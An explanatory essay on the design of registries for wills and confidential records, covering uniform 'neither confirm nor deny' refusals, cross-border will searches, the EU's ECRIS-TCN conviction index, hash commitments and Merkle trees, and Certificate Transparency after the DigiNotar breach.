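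Under the Basel Convention, a will is registered if the testator says nothing, even where the testator may object, whereas in California silence counts against registration. The default matters most when a client can no longer answer. Lawyers can easily avoid the problem by asking each client about registration at the signing and writing down the answer.

Article 8 of the Washington Convention's uniform law requires the lawyer to ask only about where the will is to be kept. A cautious testator has reason to leave the place off her certificate, because the certificate has no release condition and anyone who finds her copy can read it. Even without the place, the certificate would reveal that there is a will. Plantard thought that a country could design a register that kept the will's existence secret too.

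### When a refusal is an answer

A registry can refuse every improper request and still reveal who has an entry. Suppose a man writes to a registry to ask whether his living aunt has made a will. The clerks may not disclose the entries of living people, so if they find one, they reply that they cannot release the information. If they find none, they reply "no entry", since there seems to be nothing to protect. The nephew therefore learns from a refusal that his aunt has made a will. If he is unsure how the office works, he can ask about a few friends who he knows have never made one and see whether the reply differs.

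The U.S. Department of Justice's *Privacy "Glomarization"* (1986) warned federal agencies about the same mistake with investigation files. If an agency answers "no records" to nine requests about named people and then refuses to confirm or deny on the tenth, it reveals that the tenth person has a file. The remedy is to refuse to confirm or deny in all such cases, whether or not records exist. Americans call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a submarine-retrieval ship whose CIA links were the subject of a 1970s lawsuit.

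Britain has much the same practice. *When to refuse to confirm or deny holding information*, from the freedom of information regulator, the ICO, says public bodies can refuse to confirm or deny even when they hold nothing. It cites a tribunal's explanation that such refusals would otherwise have little point, because each one would amount to an admission that the information existed. North Rhine-Westphalia applied the principle to wills in 2008. Its regulation allowed officials to tell outsiders about an entry "or the absence of an entry" only after the testator had died.

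Sometimes the lack of an entry is what needs to be kept secret. A man may have told his second wife that he has provided for her in his will, and a reply of "no entry" would expose him. The ICO's guidance gives the example of the Ministry of Defence refusing to confirm or deny that it had information about certain advanced weapons. A hostile power would have learned from a denial that it needed no counter-measures.

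#### Saying no to everyone

An agency could also make its replies uniform by answering "no records" every time. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, guidelines that Attorney General Meese issued in 1987 allowed agencies to tell a requester that no responsive records existed when the only ones they had were in special categories excluded from the freedom of information law. This conceals even the possibility that such records exist, provided that all the agencies word their replies consistently. It would be a bad choice for wills, because a son who is told "no entry" while his mother is alive may never ask again, whereas he would know to come back if the registry told him that it answers only on proof of death.

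Computer scientists have a precise test for such replies. *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (2024), a paper on databases that must keep some facts secret, describes confidentiality as guaranteed only if the answers from a database with secrets are the same as those from one without them. Take two registers, *R* and *R′*, that are identical except that *R* contains the aunt's entry. Write *A*(*R*, *q*) for the reply that *R* gives to a question *q*. While the aunt is alive, the registry needs

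*A*(*R*, *q*) = *A*(*R′*, *q*)

for every question the nephew can ask. Then no reply can show him which of the two registers he is dealing with. The clerks with two kinds of letter fail this test at the first question, while a standard letter refusing all information about living people passes.

A database that refuses a question whenever the true answer would reveal too much can still leak information through its refusals, as *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) points out. Suppose a payroll database gives the highest salary in any group unless the answer would pin down one person's pay. The highest salary among Ann, Bob and Cara is €90,000. Someone then asks for the highest between Ann and Bob. If it is also €90,000, the database can answer, because either of them could be the one who earns it. If it is lower, the database refuses because the answer would show that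 Cara earns €90,000, but the refusal shows this too.

The leak occurs because the decision to refuse depends on the secret data. Kenthapadi and his co-authors solve this by basing the decision only on what the inquirer already knows. The Basel rule meets this condition because it relies on a death certificate. The nephew knows before he writes whether he has proof of his aunt's death, so he learns nothing new from a refusal for lack of proof. A rule under which clerks read each entry and refused only where disclosure seemed harmful might look kinder, but every refusal would give the inquirer a hint about what the entry contained.

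American agencies cannot follow this approach completely. The Justice Department told them to search and review their files before refusing, because the files might show that the person had died, that the government had already confirmed the investigation, or that the public interest required disclosure. The ICO lets British bodies refuse without first checking whether they hold anything. If staff do search, they must make sure that nothing else about the reply reveals what they found. For example, American agencies may charge for the time they spend locating files, and a large bill could suggest a thick file. Luxembourg charges a flat €10 for an electronic search or €20 for one on paper, payable in advance, so the fee does not depend on what the search finds.

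#### Asking again

Replies also have to be uniform over time. The Isle of Man Government's *Neither confirm nor deny* gives the example of an authority that says it does not hold some information and, when the same person asks again, refuses to confirm or deny. The requester may conclude that the authority now has it. If a wills registry's replies changed in this way, a nephew who wrote every month could learn that his aunt had made a will and roughly when.

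Rumours are not a good reason to make an exception. In one of the ICO's examples, London's police refused to confirm or deny whether they held Special Branch files on a far-right party, although former officers had talked in a BBC documentary about infiltrating the party. The tribunal upheld the refusal because an official yes or no would be a much firmer basis for conclusions than a television programme. By the same reasoning, a registry should refuse to answer about a living testator even if many people have already heard about the will.

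Uniform refusals can also protect institutions that only want to avoid embarrassment. Information Rights and Wrongs, a blog on information law, reports that a tribunal rejected the ICO's argument that an English hospital trust could refuse to say whether it held a consultants' review of its management. A trade journal had already written about the review, and the trust had confirmed that it held other reviews. Wills registries seldom face this objection, because the public has little claim to know whether a living person has made a will.

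### Who has been asking

A registry that makes inquirers identify themselves also creates a record of who asked about whom. Luxembourg requires an applicant's identity and address. According to its privacy statement, the Dutch register collects personal data from people who make inquiries after a death.

This log can reveal more than the entries. The nephew's failed request shows that he has been thinking about his aunt's will while she is alive, which she might want to know. Requests from three law firms in one week about the same dead businessman suggest that his family is preparing for a lawsuit. A registry should therefore keep the log at least as secret as its entries. Unlike the entries, the log has no obvious date for ending its secrecy, since the inquirers may outlive the testator by decades.

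A registry still needs a log so that staff can notice somebody who is working through every name in a street, or investigate a clerk who looks up the neighbours. The Directoraat-Generaal Rechtspleging en Rechtshandhaving's *Schema bevindingen en aanbevelingen per onderzocht register* (2025) is a Dutch justice ministry summary of a study of other public registers. It recommends that a court in Amsterdam immediately stop asking for copies of identity documents from people who consult the register of estates, and that another court stop asking for their reasons. But for the register of couples' property agreements, it recommends sorting users into categories so that the government can measure whether the register works.

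Recording requesters by category is a sensible compromise. If a count shows that notaries made most of the requests, the government learns who needs the register without any record of which notary asked about which couple. Names are useful mainly for investigating abuse, and a registry can delete them once an investigation is no longer likely. The Dutch wills register keeps its entries permanently but promises to keep other personal data only as long as it needs them.

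### When there is no death to wait for

Death is an unusually good condition for releasing information about a will. It is certain, it is recorded by officials with no stake in the estate, and it creates the need for the will just as the testator's main reason for secrecy disappears. But other people may still have an interest in secrecy. The Justice Department treats the dead as having no privacy rights of their own under the freedom of information law, but it notes that in rare cases information about a dead person can intrude on the privacy of relatives or close associates.

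Many documents have no such event. A power of attorney that lets a daughter act for her father if he becomes unable to decide for himself is useful only while he is alive, and incapacity may come on gradually with no certificate to mark it. Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 17/2583*, a bill that set out access to Germany's registers of wills and powers of attorney, made access depend on the inquirer's role. Courts could query both registers, but notaries could query only the one for wills. Roles are fairly easy to check, since a court or a notary can log in with official credentials. But this approach excludes anyone the legislators did not think of, however good their reason for asking.

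A rule based on purpose is more flexible. The German bill also used one, limiting answers about wills to what courts and notaries need to find documents that affect an inheritance. But the registry can seldom check the purpose an inquirer states. The Dutch study recommends that the register of parental authority, which is now public, be open only to people with a demonstrable legitimate interest, and that the law include a complete list of those presumed to have one. A clerk could then mostly check the inquirer's role instead of guessing at motives.

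The register also contains the names of guardians whom parents have chosen for their children in case the parents die. The study recommends that the register stop publishing these names while the parents are alive, when the choice has no legal effect.

Disclosure requires the least judgement when a date triggers it. In 2024 the Bundesnotarkammer commented on a draft law under which the German wills register would send out notices based on testators' dates of birth, apparently to catch wills that the normal notices of death had missed. The chamber called this a dragnet function. It asked for the law to refer to the date of birth in the register rather than the true one, which is sensible because the register can act only on the date it has. But a date of birth doesn't show whether a very old testator has died, so notices sent early enough to be useful will sometimes expose living testators.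 Waiting long enough to avoid this may mean that the heirs have already given up.

Access can also end again after some years. The Justice Department considers that an official act such as an indictment ends the secrecy of an investigation, but it accepts that the fact of the investigation may become private again after many years. North Rhine-Westphalia deleted entries five years after a testator's death, or thirty years after it if a court had declared the person dead or established the time of death. The longer period perhaps allowed for missing people who had been wrongly presumed dead.

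The remaining option is to ask for the consent of the person the entry concerns. This works for secured loans, where a shop that wants credit will ask its bank to give a new lender the details. American agencies likewise release records about a living person who has waived the right to privacy in writing. Consent is least useful where the holder has something to hide, because a holder who is free to refuse probably will.

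Without an event like death, a registry usually needs someone to overrule the holder, and the choice of that person becomes the most important part of the design. An AI model, for example, has no such event, and its developer may have good commercial reasons to refuse every inquiry. If registry staff decided case by case after reading the entry, their refusals would again leak information. Requiring a court order avoids this, because the registry can refuse everyone without one, and inquirers know beforehand whether they have one. The judge will have to weigh the reasons for secrecy, and the hearing may have to be secret too, since a public application would reveal who is asking and about what.

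## From the entry to the document

Someone who wants the document can ask the registry where it is, or the registry can send a notice when the release condition occurs. Spain relies on the first method. Its central registry tells people whether a dead person made a will and before which notary, and the heirs then ask that notary for an authorised copy (Ministry of the Presidency, Justice and Relations with the Courts, 2026). This works if somebody thinks to ask and wants to know the answer.

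Germany's register uses the second method, so it does not depend on the family.

### A death in Germany

Suppose a widower dies in Leipzig. Forty years ago, he made a will before a notary in Kiel, who placed it in the custody of the local court. He never told his children. The civil registry office in Leipzig records the death and reports it electronically to the Central Register of Wills, without the family having to request this. As the Bundesnotarkammer describes the procedure, the register then searches its database for entries about him. If it finds the entry for the Kiel will, it notifies the court there that it must transfer the will to the probate court responsible for the estate, and tells the probate court what kind of document to expect. The Kiel court reports to the register when it has sent the will, and the probate court reports when it has received it.

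The notice to the probate court and the two confirmations matter because the court in Kiel might not act. If only that court were notified, a clerk could leave the notice in a drawer and nobody would know. Because the probate court is also notified, it expects a will and can ask what happened to it. The confirmations help show whether the will went missing in Kiel or on the way.

The Zentrales Testamentsregister's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, counts 1,023,864 notices of death for the year. In 63 per cent of cases, or roughly 645,000, the register found at least one entry and called on the custodian to deliver the document. At the end of 2025 the register had about 24.8 million registrations, some of them taken over from older indexes. The share of deaths with a match is rising slowly. It was 61.4 per cent in 2023 and 62.29 per cent in 2024, according to the register's *Jahresbericht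 2024*.

These figures do not mean that 63 per cent of people leave a will, because the register also covers inheritance contracts, marriage contracts, renunciations and other documents that affect who inherits. Of the new documents that the 2025 report breaks down by type, about one in eight was neither a will nor an inheritance contract. The register also omits wills that people keep at home. Whoever has one must hand it in to the probate court after the death, but the court gets no notice that it exists and so cannot ask for it.

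The procedure also depends on accurate notices of death. Civil registry offices sent 11,280 corrections in 2025, or about one for every ninety deaths. If some of these corrected a misspelt name or a wrong date of birth, the original notice may not have matched an entry.

Deaths abroad are probably a more serious gap, because the register receives no notice of them unless somebody later has them recorded in Germany. If the widower had retired to Portugal and died there, his will might stay in Kiel until somebody asked for it. A foreign court or notary can ask, but only by posting a signed and sealed form, and the reply also comes by post. According to ARERT's *Searching for documents in Germany*, a guide for lawyers from the association that links Europe's wills registers, the reply identifies the type of deed, the custodian and sometimes the probate court. Nobody abroad can learn the contents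 until the will has gone through German probate. Even then, an inquirer must prove a legal interest, as a disinherited relative could.

### Asking several countries at once

The German register can call on a German court to deliver a will, but it has no such power over a French notary. There is no European register of wills, so national registers exchange questions and answers on a shared electronic platform known by its French initials, RERT. In 2005, Belgian, French and Slovenian notaries founded the association that runs it.

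The Bundesnotarkammer's *Europäische Testamentsregisterverknüpfung (RERT)* (2022) explains how German courts and notaries use the platform. Suppose a notary in Freiburg suspects that a dead client made a will in France or Luxembourg. She fills in a form with his details, confirms that he is dead and ticks the two registers. The German register checks that the form is complete and posts the query on the platform. The French and Luxembourg registers each collect it, search their own entries and post an answer, which the German register collects and forwards to her.

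The foreign registers usually take one working day to answer, and sometimes up to four. In Notaire.be's *Hériter à travers les frontières en Europe*, a leaflet for the public, Belgian notaries promise an answer within ten days, though it usually comes within 24 hours. A positive answer names the notary who has the will, and the notary in Freiburg still has to write to that colleague to get it.

This arrangement avoids the need to maintain and protect a European database of testators, but the inquirer has to choose which countries to ask. In 2022 a query cost €15 for the first register and €5 for each further one, so the notary could have queried all ten foreign registers then available for €60. That is cheap enough for most estates that she doesn't need to guess which countries to include.

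Matching people across borders is harder. The search form has a single surname field because countries treat birth names and married names differently, and the chamber advises users to give the family name if in doubt. A search could miss a will that a woman registered under her maiden name. A 2023 upgrade that improved searches by national identity number, which many countries allow, should help.

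In 2023, apparently the latest year with published figures, the network answered 5,225 queries and found 696 wills, according to ENRWA (the same association under its English initials). That is about one will for every seven or eight queries. Most searches found no entry in the registers concerned. The association says this confirmed that there was no will, but an unregistered will could still exist.

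The number of queries seems low. According to ARERT, nearly 14 million people live in an EU country other than their own. If even one in 200 of them dies each year, that makes about 70,000 estates, most of which are apparently settled without a query. The association lists notaries' lack of awareness among its challenges. It has also had trouble adding registers. It linked 13 in 2023 and still 13 in December 2025, although 22 notaries' associations were members by then. Spain, Italy and Portugal were not on the 2023 list, although the Belgian leaflet introduces the service with the example of a couple who have bought a house in Spain for their retirement. Ukraine's notaries have since joined and can search the network.

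### An index of convictions

Asking each register separately may do for a few thousand estates a year. For criminal records, the EU decided that it did not.

Each EU member state collects records of its own citizens' convictions from across the Union, so a French court trying a Pole knows to ask Poland. No member state does this for a Brazilian. Only the countries that convicted him have the records, so a court that wanted his full history would have to ask every member state. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/816* (2019) says that these "blanket requests" burdened even countries with nothing to report. In practice, the burden deterred authorities from asking, and they relied on their own national records.

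The regulation therefore provides for a central index called ECRIS-TCN, where TCN stands for third-country nationals, meaning people who are not EU citizens. eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large databases on borders and justice, hosts the index. Under the 2019 text, a country that convicts a third-country national must enter the person's names, date and place of birth, nationality and gender, along with its own country code. It also adds aliases and identity document numbers if it has them, and fingerprints at least in the more serious cases. It may add a photograph if its own law allows. Under that text, the entry does not include the offence or the sentence. According to a European Parliament summary, information about the conviction itself is available only from the convicting country.

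#### From a hit to a record

Suppose a Brazilian man is on trial in Lyon, and a court in Lisbon convicted him of fraud six years ago. The French central authority, the office responsible for exchanging criminal records, searches the index for his name and date of birth, or for his fingerprints. This is a hit/no-hit query, so the system automatically reports only that there is no match, or that Portugal has a record, along with a reference number and the matching identity details. French officials may use those details only to check that this is the same man, and the result as a whole only to request his record. They send the request to Portugal through ECRIS, the older network for exchanging criminal records, and Portugal replies with the conviction.

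The court should not rely on the hit in the meantime. According to the preamble, a hit does not in itself mean that the person has a conviction in the country named, and only that country's criminal records can confirm it.

The match may be wrong, which is one reason for caution. The legislators noted that third-country nationals often have no identity documents, that their documents may be unreliable, and that a name can be spelled several ways in another alphabet. They regarded fingerprints as the most reliable way to identify people, but countries need not supply them for every conviction. Countries can choose to supply them only for people sentenced to at least six months in custody, or only for people convicted of offences with a maximum sentence of at least twelve months. Someone who received a small fine may therefore be in the index under his name alone, which is when he is easiest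 to confuse with somebody else.

A false hit usually becomes apparent at the next step, if somebody compares the details carefully and sees that Portugal's record concerns another man. It still wastes time and may cast suspicion on the wrong person. A missed match is harder to notice because "no hit" ends the inquiry. Under the regulation, the European Commission sets acceptable rates for both kinds of error.

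Anyone who thinks their entry is wrong can complain to the central authority of any member state, which must forward the complaint to the convicting country within ten working days. That country has to check the entry and either correct it or explain in writing why it refuses. If it corrects the entry, it must tell any other country that received conviction information after a search. An entry should be deleted no later than a month after the national record expires.

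#### What a hit gives away

Unlike an entry about a will, an entry in ECRIS-TCN reveals a good deal about the underlying record, because only people with convictions are supposed to be listed. National law may allow searches for purposes such as job vetting, licences and citizenship applications. An official who gets a hit on a job applicant learns that the applicant probably has a criminal record before any country has sent it.

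The legislators correctly answer that a hit is not proof, but that won't stop an official from inferring a conviction. The limits on use help more. Officials may use a hit only to request the record, and the system logs who made each search and why. Countries outside the EU cannot search the index, but they can ask Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors. Eurojust names a convicting country only if that country consents. Otherwise, it replies only that it has completed the procedure, whether there was no hit or the country refused. Uniform refusals of this kind also suit registries of wills.

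Another objection is that the index singles out people by nationality, since the EU has no equivalent central list of its own citizens with convictions. According to the preamble, strict access rules, safeguards and legal remedies make the system compatible with equality before the law. But these protections do not explain why the index covers only some people. A better answer is that the index gives a court roughly the same chance of finding a Brazilian's convictions as a Pole's, which are already held together in Poland.

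That answer works less well for EU citizens who also have a non-EU nationality. The index includes them too, although they have a home country in the EU that collects their convictions. The legislators argued that such people might present themselves under either nationality, so their convictions could end up in different places. This reason is practical, but it means the system treats two Frenchwomen with the same conviction differently if one also has a Moroccan passport. The first official evaluation, due four years after the index starts, must examine whether including dual nationals has helped and assess the effect on fundamental rights.

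Under the version of the EU regulation that applies from 12 June 2026, officials may also use the index to assess whether visa applicants, travellers who need advance authorisation and people undergoing border screening might be a threat. These officials are interested in the conviction itself, so a hit no longer serves only to identify whom to ask for the record.

eu-LISA planned to bring ECRIS-TCN into operation during 2026, according to its *Outlook 2026*, published early that year. In June its management board was still reviewing progress, and Biometric Update's *EU rolls out new Eurodac system with facial biometrics, interoperability* still listed the index among the tasks ahead. The index had apparently not started operating by then, seven years after its adoption, so there was no practical experience of how often false hits occur.

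### When the custodian fails

Unlike notaries and law firms, a state seldom moves or closes, which makes it an unusually durable custodian. In the invented example of Mrs Bakker, the 1994 entry gives the address of J. Postma, notary, Kerkplein 3, Groningen. By the time her son reads it thirty years later, Postma has probably retired and the building may have another use. The entry was correct when Postma filed it, but it no longer leads her son to the will.

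The basic remedy is a rule that every custodian must have a successor. The Bundesnotarkammer lists chambers of notaries among Germany's custodians, alongside courts and individual notaries, and a chamber can outlast any one office. But the registry also needs a record of who took over. It could give Postma's office a number, put that number in each entry instead of his address, and keep a separate list of who is now responsible for each number. When he retired, a single correction to the list would redirect all his entries, perhaps thousands of them. Under the American rule for secured loans, a creditor who has given up a claim must name whoever took it over. This does something similar without involving the registry, but it works only while the old creditor still responds to inquiries.

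A custodian who still has the document may refuse to produce it. A legal duty to deliver it helps, especially if somebody else knows that delivery is due. In Germany, the probate court knows when a registered document is due, and a notary who held an inheritance contract and ignored both the register and the court would risk his career. The German duty to hand in wills kept at home is much weaker in practice, because whoever finds a will may be the only person who knows about it.

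A custodian cannot deliver a will it has lost, even if it has a duty to do so. Until a document is on its way to court, the register shows only where it ought to be, although the Bundesnotarkammer writes that confirmations from custodians and courts ensure that a document's location is always known. That may be true once the document is on its way. But if a flood destroyed a will in a local court's cellar in 2015 and nobody there noticed or reported it, the entry would still show the will as held by that court. The loss might not be discovered until the testator died, when it would be too late for her to make another will.

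Regular checks could reveal that a will was missing while the testator was still alive. Every few years, the registry would send each custodian a list of the wills it was recorded as holding and ask it to confirm that they were still on its shelves. If one was missing, the custodian could tell the testator, who could sign a new one. A custodian that did not reply would also be worth investigating, since its office might have closed.

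Checking 24.8 million registrations this way would take a lot of work. Checking a random sample from each office would take less and would probably expose an office with serious problems, but it would miss most isolated losses. A careless or dishonest custodian could also confirm everything without looking. To guard against this, an inspector could ask to see some of the wills without opening their sealed envelopes.

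If the testator has died or can no longer make a will, confirmation comes too late, and only a second copy can preserve the contents of a lost will. Someone other than the custodian would have to keep that copy, and the contents could leak from there too. For most testators, a warning in time to sign a new will is probably better protection than a second copy.

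## Tying an entry to one exact document

A custodian can confirm every few years that it still has a will and then hand over the wrong one. Suppose the successor to Mrs Bakker's notary sends her son a will dated 12 September 1994 that leaves nearly everything to a cousin. Its type, date and notary match the entry in the register. They would also match if someone had replaced the second page last year, because the entry contains nothing about the text.

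A registry could close this gap by keeping a copy of every will. Haber and Stornetta (1991) considered a similar service in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, because they wanted a way to prove that a digital document existed on a given date. They called the service a "digital safety-deposit box" and rejected it for reasons that also apply to wills. It could read everything it stored, would need room for documents of any length, and might lose or damage its copies or help a client falsify a date. They proposed that clients send a hash instead.

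A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, commonly 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Computing a hash is quick, but with a good function nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash, or to find two files with the same hash. If the notary had filed a hash of the will along with the five Basel items, the son could compute the hash of the file he received and compare the two. If they matched, he would know he had the exact file the notary registered, and the registry would never have held a copy. The same comparison works for a file of model weights.

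Hashing works less neatly for paper documents. Scanning the same page twice produces slightly different files with unrelated hashes, so the notary has to keep the original scan as well as the will. A mismatch also doesn't show how much has changed. Someone may have forged a bequest, or a clerk may have opened the file and saved it in a newer format.

### A secret that anyone can guess

A hash hides a long, unpredictable text quite well, but not a short one. Suppose a laboratory registers the hash of a secret test score between 0.0 and 100.0, in steps of a tenth. A rival can hash each of the 1,001 possible scores until one matches the registered hash. An ordinary computer can do this almost at once, without breaking the hash function or running it backwards.

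Wills are also exposed to this, because many follow a notary's standard wording. A nephew who has the template and knows the family might only have to try each relative's name as the heir.

The remedy is a commitment. The holder of the document *m* picks a random value *r*, say of 256 bits, puts it in front of the document and publishes

*C* = *H*(*r* || *m*)

where *H* is the hash function and || means that one string follows the other. To open the commitment later, the holder reveals *r* and *m*, and anyone can recompute *C*. A commitment is hiding if *C* gives outsiders no usable information about *m* before the holder opens it. It is binding if the holder cannot open the same *C* to a different document.

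The rival now has to guess *r* along with the score. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible values of *r*, a 78-digit number, so the rival can't try them all.

Binding is a little harder to guarantee, because the holder chooses both *r* and *m* and can prepare a fraud before publishing anything. To cheat, he needs two different inputs with the same hash. For a hash of *n* bits, finding such a pair by brute force takes about 2^(*n*/2) attempts, while an outsider needs about 2^*n* to find an input that fits a given hash. With 256 bits, the holder still needs about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is far too many. But if the length of *r* isn't fixed, he can cheat without searching. A laboratory that committed to a score of "95.0" could later claim that the 9 was the last character of *r* and that the score was "5.0", and the hash would still match. The rules should therefore fix the length of *r* in advance.

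#### Losing the random value

If the holder loses *r*, nobody can check the commitment, even with the genuine document, because even the holder cannot feasibly guess its 256 random bits.

A registry has to decide how to treat a lost *r*. Haber and Stornetta treated a time-stamp as invalid if nobody could produce the document that fits it. A similar rule for *r* seems necessary, since otherwise a holder who regrets what he committed to can simply report *r* as lost. The rule also penalizes people who lose *r* through carelessness, so the holder should keep a second copy somewhere else. That copy needs protection too, because anyone who has both *r* and *C* can find the score by trying at most 1,001 possibilities. The holder could give half of *r* to each of two people, who would each still have 2¹²⁸ possibilities to try.

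Even if each commitment is binding, the holder can make several. A laboratory could register commitments to ten different scores for the same test and later open only the convenient one. The registry can prevent this by numbering the entries for each test and showing how many there are.

#### Entries that outlive their hash function

A will may go unread for fifty years, and hash functions do not always stay secure that long. SHA-1 was once a standard choice, but in 2017 researchers produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash.

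Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, worked out how to renew an old stamp. Before the old method fails, the client stamps the document and its old certificate together, using a better method. This shows that the certificate existed before anyone could forge one. Haber and Stornetta's earlier paper had suggested renewing the certificate alone. The 1992 paper corrected this mistake, because if someone can find collisions for the old hash function, a new stamp on the old hash no longer establishes which document the hash came from.

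A registry that does not hold the documents cannot renew its own entries, so every custodian has to take out every document and compute a new hash. The best time to do this is probably during the regular check that a will is still on the shelf, if the registry carries out such checks.

### Keeping the registry honest

If the entry includes a hash of the will, the son can detect a custodian swapping the will, but not a registry clerk changing the hash, deleting the entry or adding a backdated one.

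Haber and Stornetta dealt with back-dating by linking the time-stamps. Each certificate includes details of the previous one, along with a hash that depends on all those before it. To back-date a document, the service would have to insert its certificate between ones that clients already hold. The only remaining fraud is to create a chain of false certificates longer than a checker is willing to follow. The scheme relies on clients to keep their certificates and to answer when a stranger asks about them.

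Their second scheme needs no central service. The document's hash selects, effectively at random, the witnesses who must sign and date it. If half of all possible witnesses were corrupt and the scheme required 40 signatures, a forger would have to try about a trillion hashes to find one that selected only corrupt witnesses.

But following a chain is slow. If the nearest certificate the checker trusts is *N* documents away, the check can take *N* steps. Bayer and his co-authors cut this to about log₂ *N* steps by arranging the hashes in a tree.

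#### A tree of four entries

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy function that combines two numbers. It multiplies the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adds the results and keeps the last two digits. Suppose the hashes of four entries are 17, 42, 08 and 63.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combine entries 1 and 2 | 3 × 17 + 7 × 42 = 345 | 45 |
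| Combine entries 3 and 4 | 3 × 8 + 7 × 63 = 465 | 65 |
| Combine the two results | 3 × 45 + 7 × 65 = 590 | 90 |

The registry publishes the last number, 90, which is the root of the tree. With a real hash function and entry hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄, the root is *H*(*H*(*h*₁ || *h*₂) || *H*(*h*₃ || *h*₄)).

The person who filed the third entry wants proof that it is on the list. She already has its hash, 08, and the registry sends her 63 and 45. She combines 08 with 63 to get 65, then 45 with 65 to get 90, which is the published root. If the registry had altered her entry so that its hash became 09, the same steps would give 68 and then 11. The toy function is useless for security because anyone can find other numbers that lead to 90, which nobody can do with a real hash function.

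Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, proving that an entry is among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Sending the hashes of all million entries would take 32 megabytes.

The proof includes the hash of a neighbouring entry (the 63 in the example), which is a risk if the registry's entries are secret. A relative might guess everything in an entry about a will and check the guess against the hash. Each entry in the tree should therefore be a commitment with its own random value.

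#### Growth without rewriting

A week later, three more entries arrive and combine to give 26. The new root is 52, the last two digits of 3 × 90 + 7 × 26 = 452. The registry sends 26 as a consistency proof to anyone who remembers the old root, 90. That person combines 90 with 26, gets 52, and knows that the first four entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order.

Usually the old list does not exactly fill one side of the tree, so the proof needs more hashes. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a standard for public logs of website certificates, gives an example in which a list grows from three entries to seven and the proof takes four hashes. For a list of a million entries, the proof takes at most 21.

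Neither proof helps an inquirer check an answer of "no entry". The tree holds entries in the order they arrived, so a will's entry could be anywhere in it. The inquirer must either read every entry or trust the registry's search.

#### Two lists

A dishonest registry can also keep two lists. It shows the notary one that includes Mrs Bakker's will and shows her son one that doesn't. Both lists grow properly and all the proofs are correct, so the notary and the son can detect the fraud only by comparing roots. If the registry signs each root together with the number of entries, anyone who obtains two different signed roots for the same number can prove misconduct.

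Bayer and his co-authors suggested printing the root in a newspaper, which libraries in many places keep on microfilm. A company called Surety has used this method since 1995. *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020) includes photographs of Haber in 2018 with the current hash in the *New York Times*. To keep two conflicting lists, Surety would have to get two versions of the newspaper printed. A registry of wills could use the same method without revealing anything about its testators, because the root of a tree of commitments contains no names.

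### Certificate Transparency

When someone opens a bank's website, the server presents a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority states that a particular public key belongs to the bank's domain name. The matching private key stays on the bank's server. Browsers trust many authorities, and normally any of them can issue a certificate for any domain, so a break-in at one endangers every website.

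DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that began in 1998 as a venture of notaries, was attacked in 2011. According to *Black Tulip*, the report by the security firm Fox-IT (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), an intruder entered its network in June and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. The investigators identified 531 false certificates and warned that the list was incomplete. Somebody used one for Google's domains to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, nearly all in Iran. The attack became public at the end of August, after Google's Chrome browser warned an Iranian user about the certificate.

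*DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (Prins, 2011), an interim report, found that the serial number of the false Google certificate was not in DigiNotar's records, so nobody knew how many others were missing. A browser that queried DigiNotar about a number it had no record of would normally have received the answer "good". The company, which later went bankrupt, changed this to "revoked" on 1 September. The intruder had also tampered with the log files, which were mostly on the same servers as the software that issued the certificates, so the absence of a suspicious entry did not show that no false certificate had been issued.

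If an issuer keeps the only list of the certificates it has issued, a breach of its systems can compromise the list too. Work on a public list began in 2011, according to the encyclopedia article *Certificate Transparency*, and Google engineers submitted a draft standard in 2012.

#### What the logs record

A Certificate Transparency log is a list of website certificates, stored in a hash tree that anyone can read. It holds the full certificates because they are public documents anyway. It never receives the private keys, which are the sensitive part.

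Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft, called a precertificate, to several logs. Each log operator returns a signed timestamp as a promise to add the entry within a set time. The authority puts the timestamps into the final certificate, where the browser checks them. The draft is needed because the authority can't finish the certificate until it has the timestamps. Anyone may submit certificates, but the logs accept only those that lead back to a recognised authority, which keeps out junk.

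The logs make false certificates visible but do not stop anyone from issuing them, so someone has to check the entries. A bank, or a monitoring service that it pays, checks new entries for certificates in the bank's name that the bank never ordered. Laurie and his co-authors calculate that a false certificate could be in use for up to twice the permitted delay in adding an entry before anyone could find it in a log. *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* requires newer logs to add each entry within a minute.

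#### How browsers enforce logging

Chrome began requiring certificates to be logged in 2015, starting with extended-validation certificates, for which the authority checks the owner's identity more thoroughly. According to Chromium's *Certificate Transparency* documentation, unlogged ones lost their special status, but users saw no warning. The rule now covers all publicly trusted certificates and is much stricter. The *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires timestamps from two logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days and from three for a longer one. The logs must have at least two different operators between them. A certificate that doesn't meet these requirements fails validation. Firefox has enforced a similar rule on desktop computers since version 135 (Keeler, 2025, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*).

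Such a penalty would be too harsh for unregistered wills, but it is bearable here because the website's owner can get another certificate, often the same day.

Requiring two operators makes fraud harder but still possible. Hardenize's *Chrome Removes One Google Log Requirement from CT Policy* points out that several operators could collude to sign timestamps for a certificate and then keep it out of their logs. To catch this, someone has to collect the timestamps that browsers encounter and check that the logs contain the certificates. Checking can compromise privacy, because a user who asks a log about a certificate reveals which website she has visited. Laurie and his colleagues also concede that a log can show different lists to different people, and they leave methods for comparing roots outside the standard. Until such methods are widely used, people have to trust the operators to some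 extent. Google does some of the checking itself. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a monitor that tests the logs for missing certificates and inconsistent trees, with engineers on call to respond.

#### The names in the logs

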